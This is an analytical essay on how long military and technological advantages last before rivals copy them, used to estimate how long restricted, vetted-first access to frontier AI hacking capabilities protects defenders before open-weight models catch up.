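*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the best weapons have become much harder to copy because they have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million.

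Complexity raises two obstacles to imitation. An imitator needs laboratories, test equipment and precise machine tools before it can use stolen plans. Soviet spies obtained information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, for example, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The imitator also lacks the tacit knowledge that engineers learn through practice and cannot fully write down. American officials had the same problem when they tried to reproduce a material for nuclear warheads that American workers had made in the 1980s. Most of the experts had left and the records were thin, so the work took ten years and more than $90 million.

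Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, even though the country had little experience of building warships and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. By 1910–11 German companies could make modern turbines without foreign partners. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones.

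China had far more help in copying the F-22, a fighter designed to be hard to detect by radar. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs. It also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines from 2010 to 2015. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, but with older engines, and Gilli and Gilli judged that after more than twenty years of work it was still inferior to the F-22.

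Those twenty years are counted from the start of China's programme in the late 1990s, whereas the British–German figure is counted from the rival's first ship, so the two durations are not directly comparable. America's advantage began when the F-22 became operational in 2005. China had a stealth fighter in service 12 years later, which is still more than twice the German figure. The American lead in quality was about 14 years old and had not ended when the article appeared.

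The gap has narrowed since 2019. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* describes the 50 or so J-20s of 2020 as relatively immature. By mid-2025 China had about 300 J-20s in service, compared with the 194 F-22s that Gilli and Gilli count. It was also building about 120 a year of an upgraded version that RUSI calls technologically mature. If this version equals the F-22, which RUSI does not say, the American lead lasted about 20 years. If having any stealth fighter is enough, the lead lasted 12 years. Adding the F-22 to the nine cases at either figure would raise the median time to replication from 4.1 to about 4.6 years.

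In an interview, Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, the Gillis recount that political scientists mostly objected that a state with enough will finds a way. Mauro Gilli replied that mass mobilisation had worked for the Soviet Union in the first half of the twentieth century but was no longer enough by the 1970s. His reply is persuasive for jet engines, where China's spending has plainly not produced a quick solution. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because a determined rival may not need to copy the technology. Gady pointed out that an anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million and an American aircraft carrier more than $13 billion. Similarly, Germany had a receiver that detected signals from magnetron radar 19 months before it had a magnetron radar of its own.

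Mauro Gilli also said in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded. Six years later, according to RUSI, Russia was launching hundreds of small one-way attack drones at Ukraine alongside its missiles, which made the missiles much harder to intercept. The theory explains why the best aircraft are hard to copy, but an adversary with a simpler weapon can still do a lot of damage.

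### Having a technology and using it well

According to Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, a technology's cost and the disruption it causes within an army or navy determine how quickly it spreads. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) gives the aircraft carrier as an example. Britain invented it in 1918 but used its aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used it as a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed.

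By the same theory, equipment with commercial uses spreads faster than equipment that only armed forces want, and software spreads faster than hardware. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the nineteenth century, because companies had reasons of their own to build railways. Prussia was the first to combine the three into a way of moving and commanding large armies, which gave it an advantage for a time even though its rivals already had all three.

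The theory fits both ends of the table fairly well. Foil strips were cheap and any bomber crew could drop them, while nuclear weapons were expensive and had no civilian market. The theory is harder to test precisely, because "organisational upheaval" has no agreed measure. Gilli and Gilli tried to test it on the spread of suicide bombing, and the exchange that followed in H-Diplo/ISSF was partly about whether an organisation's size was a fair measure.

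Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, disagree with Horowitz about technologies with many uses across the economy, such as electricity. Horowitz thinks such a technology is likely to reach armed forces around the world quickly and narrow the gaps between them if civilian companies lead its development. Ding and Dafoe expect it to spread slowly and to favour countries that already have a strong civilian industry to support it.

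Ding and Dafoe's evidence is the electrification of armed forces up to the end of the First World War. The first practical dynamos date from 1866, but even the leading armed forces did not widely adopt the two military uses they track until just before the war. Later adopters took until the 1920s or beyond. Some of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Some of the delay was due to staffing. An electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

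Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which relied on foreign suppliers. In 1914 Russia's army was so short of signalling equipment and trained operators that German forces could read its marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners at the Battle of Tannenberg.

Russia's general poverty could explain this just as well, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, a narrower technology from the same period. Russia nearly kept up there. It had 18 modern submarines before the war and launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912. This makes poverty a less likely explanation, though the comparison covers only one technology and two countries. Britain also had far more reason than Russia to invest in naval communications.

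Much of the disagreement comes from using different end points. Horowitz mainly describes when other countries can get a technology, while Ding and Dafoe describe when an armed force has worked it into nearly everything it does. A country can reach the first point decades before the second, as Russia did when it built good electric mines but could not equip its army with telephones and radios. Horowitz also accepts that military versions of a civilian technology may be hard to copy, which would let the leaders keep their advantage. The two sides still disagree about whether easy access narrows the gap in power. On electricity, the evidence favours Ding and Dafoe.

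The two end points can be far apart, because a state can concentrate its best people on one device without raising the standard of everything else. The Soviet Union matched both American bombs within about four years, yet a 1969 CIA assessment, quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), found no major branch of Soviet industry whose average technology matched that of the United States or Western Europe.

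Gilli and Gilli's argument conflicts more sharply with Agarwal and Gort's finding that commercial competitors arrive much sooner than they used to. Both can be true, because the two studies cover different goods. A commercial competitor needs only a product that customers will buy, but a fighter aircraft has to match an opponent that is trying to shoot it down, so a slightly worse copy may be of little use. The nine cases show no clear trend in either direction. Times to replication range from 0.2 to 5.2 years for advantages that began before 1960, and from 1.7 to 16 years for later ones.

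### Cases missing from the table

All nine holders were British or American. Both countries have opened many of their archives, and most of the histories are in English, so a Soviet or Chinese lead of the same length would be less likely to appear here. The cases also overlap, so they provide less information than nine unrelated cases would. The two bombs involved the same rivals and some of the same scientists, and the magnetron and Window were used in the same air war.

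Historians write about technologies that mattered and about secrets whose loss makes a good story, such as those lost to a spy at Los Alamos or when a bomber was shot down near Rotterdam. They rarely write books about minor advantages that an enemy copied in a few weeks, and leaving these out makes the typical period of exclusive use look longer than it was.

Secrets that nobody has revealed have the opposite effect. If two more methods like differential cryptanalysis exist, each 30 years old and still unknown to outsiders, the years observed rise from 43.5 to 103.5 with no new endings, so the yearly rate of endings falls from 0.207 to 0.087. The estimated chance of exclusivity lasting two years rises from 66 to 84 per cent, but the median time to replication rises only from 4.1 to 5 years. Medians are therefore the safer figures to take from this record, although nobody can calculate how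 many such secrets exist.

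## What the record suggests for vetted-first access to AI

No single past case matches vetted-first access to AI. A closed model resembles radar in some respects and GPS or the atomic bomb in others.

| Feature of AI in 2026 | Closest past case | Effect on the exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| Several private developers at about the same level | Radar in the 1930s | Shorter |
| Published research methods | Public-key encryption after 1976 | Shorter |
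| Weights that anyone can copy once they are out | PGP and EternalBlue | Shorter |
| Very expensive computing power | Enriched uranium | Longer, but mainly against small developers |
| Use through a service that the owner monitors | GPS | Longer |
| Models that developers use privately before announcing them | Differential cryptanalysis | Longer, by an amount outsiders cannot see |

Kyle Dotterrer, a captain at the US Army's Cyber Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons in a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. Governments can keep enriched uranium from one another, but AI chips are sold commercially, and developers publish in detail how they train their models. Dotterrer concludes that rivals now copy a discovery within months or even weeks, so the lasting advantage goes to whoever puts new models to use fastest.

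This probably understates how scarce computing power is. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the standard size for a leading developer, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading models. Such costs keep the number of leading developers small, much as the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium limits the number of nuclear states. But they give no leading developer much of an advantage over the others, so OpenAI could follow Anthropic within weeks.

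The best reason to expect longer periods of vetted-first access is that AI companies can control who uses their models by offering them as a service. The US government could degrade GPS for the whole world because it owned every satellite, and Anthropic can close any account. But more than a dozen AI labs are not far behind the leaders, as Porteous and Kaplan point out, so a customer whom one company turns away can try another.

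### Whether restrictions fail

Access to Mythos is easier to restrict than encryption software was in the 1990s, because Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers and cannot copy the model itself. People who doubt that governments can restrict AI often cite the encryption controls of that decade. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the usual lesson is that export controls struggle against software that people can copy for almost nothing. No rule could have withdrawn RSA, for example, once it was in print. But when the Commerce Department issued its order in June, the models were unavailable within hours, to defenders as well as everyone else.

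Vetted-first access becomes comparable to encryption controls once somebody publishes the weights of a similar model, because nobody can recall GLM-5.3, just as nobody could recall PGP. Encryption controls still left most foreign browsers with weak encryption after PGP, but a similar partial success would not help with AI because attackers can download GLM-5.3. Restricting abilities it already has mostly stops people who obey the rules, many of them defenders.

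Woodward and Rogoyski answer that a restriction that eventually fails still "fails slowly". They are warning that countries that depend on American models could suffer real harm during months or years without them. Supporters of vetted-first access want attackers to face the same delay.

Denying access can also persuade others to build their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised that any company could run it on its own machines. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of the traffic among the top models in 2026.

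This evidence does not show that the order improved any rival's model. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June. The move to Chinese models also began long before Washington restricted an American one, and low prices probably explain much of that move. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip restrictions may have pushed China to develop cheaper models. This is plausible, but nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips.

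The June order is more likely to affect how governments spend money over several years. Woodward and Rogoyski think the mere possibility of losing GPS led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They expect assurances about AI to be even less credible, because the companies also have duties to shareholders and creditors. After the order, the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

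A national AI programme takes years, so this reaction will barely shorten a head start of a few months, though it could shorten later ones. Foreign users have less reason to leave if a company vets them individually than if a government order excludes them all.

Porteous and Kaplan defend temporary restrictions when the government uses the time to build a replacement. They say Selective Availability was "not a failure", because it stayed in place during the years it took to develop regional jamming and plan a better military signal. The record supports them on the replacement, but there is little evidence that the restriction protected anyone in the meantime. The government switched it off for the Gulf War, and differential GPS had undone most of its effect by 1995. They add that ignoring legitimate fears would have been a failure, but that is a reason to have tried the restriction, not evidence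 that it worked.

Porteous and Kaplan propose replacing broad limits on AI with "targeted denial", which means checking customers' identities, refusing service to known attackers and monitoring use. Anthropic's October tiers are similar. None of these measures affects somebody running an open-weight model on their own machines. Porteous and Kaplan also want work on stronger protections, such as hardware that can prove what it is running, but complain that such research has "the budget and timescale of a side project".

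The replacement is more obvious for software flaws, because once a company has repaired its software, an attacker can no longer exploit the old flaw, even with a better model. Ee and Kraprayoon base their case for managed access on such repairs. They compare restricting a model to a Covid lockdown, which gives people time to get vaccinated. China kept infections down for two years, but many of its old people were still unvaccinated when the controls ended, and a wave of deaths followed. To avoid wasting the time that restricting a model provides, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that a water company or hospital could use, and send engineers to install them.

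The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions work only in the short term, concentrate power in a few companies, and divert money and attention from repairs. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. That cut would hurt defenders, but the article does not show that restricting models led to the proposal, and Project Glasswing paid for repairs while limiting access. The Stimson Center's disagreement with Ee and Kraprayoon is narrower than it sounds, since it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos and they accept that a restriction is useless by itself.

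The release of GLM-5.3 was a rough test of how much the restriction had mattered. More than a month later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had changed and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. A burst of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word.

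This test is inconclusive because defenders had already been making repairs for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 arrived. The quiet first month might mean that people had exaggerated the danger, that the repairs had worked, or that attackers needed longer to get started.

### Estimates for three kinds of capability

Writing exploits is the clearest example of a skill that any leading developer will soon reach. The end point that matters most for vetted-first access is when an open-weight model matches the restricted one at that skill, because attackers then need nobody's approval.

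The pooled rate from the nine past cases is much too slow for AI. At 0.207 endings a year, a rival would have had about a 1 per cent chance of appearing within 23 days of the Mythos announcement, as GPT-5.5 did. Counting from February raises the chance to about 4 per cent. Radar and Window are better matches because several countries had each idea independently, and a rival had radar after zero days and Window after 75. But a second company that also vets its users does not give attackers access.

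No past case is a good guide to the open-weight match, so the 2026 measurements have to do most of the work:

- AISI put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in July.
- GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits in just under five months. CAISI later rated it the best open-weight model for hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that longer gap for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests.

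Waiting for the next open release could also add about two months to the lag. A reasonable estimate is therefore four to nine months from the first vetted access, most likely about six.

Official and industry warnings fit this range. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reports a June statement in which intelligence partners of the United States said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in late August that organisations had only months to prepare. GLM-5.3's weights came out at about the same time.

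Each stronger model starts a new period of vetted-first access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 1 September it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Defenders may therefore get a series of short head starts, each useful mainly for fixing flaws that earlier models could not find or exploit.

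**If a skill needs very large computing power**, rivals as rich as the leader could still follow within months. The estimate here is for a developer with about a tenth of the required computing power. The closest past cases are the two bombs and spy satellites, which a determined superpower matched in 1.7 to 4.1 years.

The computing power needed for a fixed level of ability falls much faster than the cost of enriching uranium did in the 1940s. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods alone halve it about every eight months. Dotterrer's figure, a threefold improvement each year, is almost the same. If a skill needs K times as much computing power as a follower has, the wait in months is about

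T = 8 × log₂ K.

For K = 10, that gives 27 months. If the follower's computing power also doubles every year, the gap halves every 4.8 months and the wait falls to 16 months. Nobody knows K in advance, but values from 4 to 30 give waits of 10 to 39 months across both cases, or roughly one to three years.

No current skill clearly belongs in this class. Exploit writing looked like a candidate in April, but Z.ai closed most of the gap by further training a model it already had. A follower could also avoid much of the cost by distilling a leading model or stealing its weights.

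The computing power a model needs can also limit who runs it after its release. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which is more than most individual hackers own. But they could rent the chips or use the model through a company that hosts it. Dotterrer writes that the abilities of leading models reach consumer hardware within about a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers found the weaknesses in the months before, while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The exclusive period for a secret finding like this ends when somebody else finds the same weakness, whether or not they announce it.

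Secrets of this kind used to last for years. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years, and the average exploit in the RAND study lasted 6.9 years. At the 2026 pace of finding software flaws, that average would fall to about three years, but a flaw in mathematics may be harder to find than one in a program.

The joint statement suggests that such secrets last an even shorter time, though it does not establish whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, two groups made the same discovery within months of each other, and an average life of one year is more plausible than three. Assuming a constant risk of discovery, half of such secrets would be discovered by others within 8 months if the average is one year, and within 25 months if it is three. The estimate is therefore about eight months to two years.

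Anthropic and OpenAI may have hastened rediscovery by making an announcement. They named no algorithm, but rivals now know that there is something to find and that it does not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. IBM avoided this risk by keeping quiet about differential cryptanalysis. But Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to speak, because few organisations would replace their cryptography quickly without knowing why.

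A rival also has to be sure that an attack works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two earlier results from Mythos Preview: an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version. The AES result only speeds up an attack, and a rival who finds a weakness of that kind may take longer to trust it. A computer-checked proof would help, but experts would still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

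| Capability | Estimate | What would shorten it | What would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill that any leading developer will soon reach | 4 to 9 months | Theft of the weights, or an open-weight model less than four months behind on the hardest hacking tests | Two generations of open-weight models in a row more than nine months behind, or Chinese export rules that cover published weights |
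| Skill that needs very large computing power | 1 to 3 years | An early match by a developer with a tenth of the computing power | Followers that adopt the best methods but still cannot match the skill until they get more chips |
| Single secret finding | 8 months to 2 years | A third group reporting the same weakness, or a public model finding it without hints | Equally good models repeatedly searching the same cipher and missing it |

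Anthropic and OpenAI could make the last observation themselves by giving the same cipher to several models that have not seen the answer and counting how often each finds the weakness.

### How much of the period defenders can use

Defenders cannot use the whole exclusive period, because they need time to get access and make repairs:

useful time = exclusive period − (time to get access + time to find and fix flaws + time to install the fixes).

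Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Suppose a defender needs 30 days to find and fix its first batch of flaws and 14 days to install the fixes.

| Defender | Days to get access | Days to find and fix | Days to install | Useful days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Glasswing member | 0 | 30 | 14 | 99 |
| Water company that joined on 2 June | 56 | 30 | 14 | 43 |
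| The same water company, if slow to install | 56 | 30 | 90 | −33 |
| Independent researcher with access from 6 October | 182 | 30 | 14 | −83 |

A positive number is the time left for more repairs. A negative number means attackers could download a comparable model before the first repairs were in place. Installing fixes in 14 days instead of 90 helps the water company more than joining Glasswing on the first day would have.

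Fourteen days is optimistic for most organisations. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a government survey in which only 32 per cent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many companies spend little on security because attackers have rarely bothered with them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make each attack cheaper, which would make such companies worth attacking.

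Fixes need to be installed as well as written, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could reliably and cheaply build exploits from Firefox fixes before the fixes reached users. Publishing fixes was less risky before any open-weight model could do this so well, which is another reason to finish repairs within the head start.

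A few months of vetted-first access can be enough when a few organisations can make the repairs for everyone. A browser company, for example, can fix its own code and send the update to all its users automatically. A short period is also more useful if a replacement already exists. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green said in July that "this could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the move to post-quantum methods was already under way.

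Even then, the timing is tight. Anthropic and OpenAI originally planned to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. If the weaknesses have an average life of one to three years, the chance that somebody else finds them between 5 December and the end of June is 17 to 43 per cent. The most critical systems should be safe sooner, but organisations that take several years will face a much higher risk. New cryptography also cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

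A longer period of exclusive access does little to help an organisation that cannot act on what it learns. GCHQ, for example, never used its six-year lead in public-key encryption. Hospitals and utilities have a similar problem with security updates because they run their systems all day. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that installing every update would be disruptive and often unnecessary. Mythos also costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so many of these organisations cannot afford to use it regularly. Six more months would not solve either problem. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt recommend building AI tools that suggest other protections when an operator cannot install an update, and using cheaper models where they are good enough.
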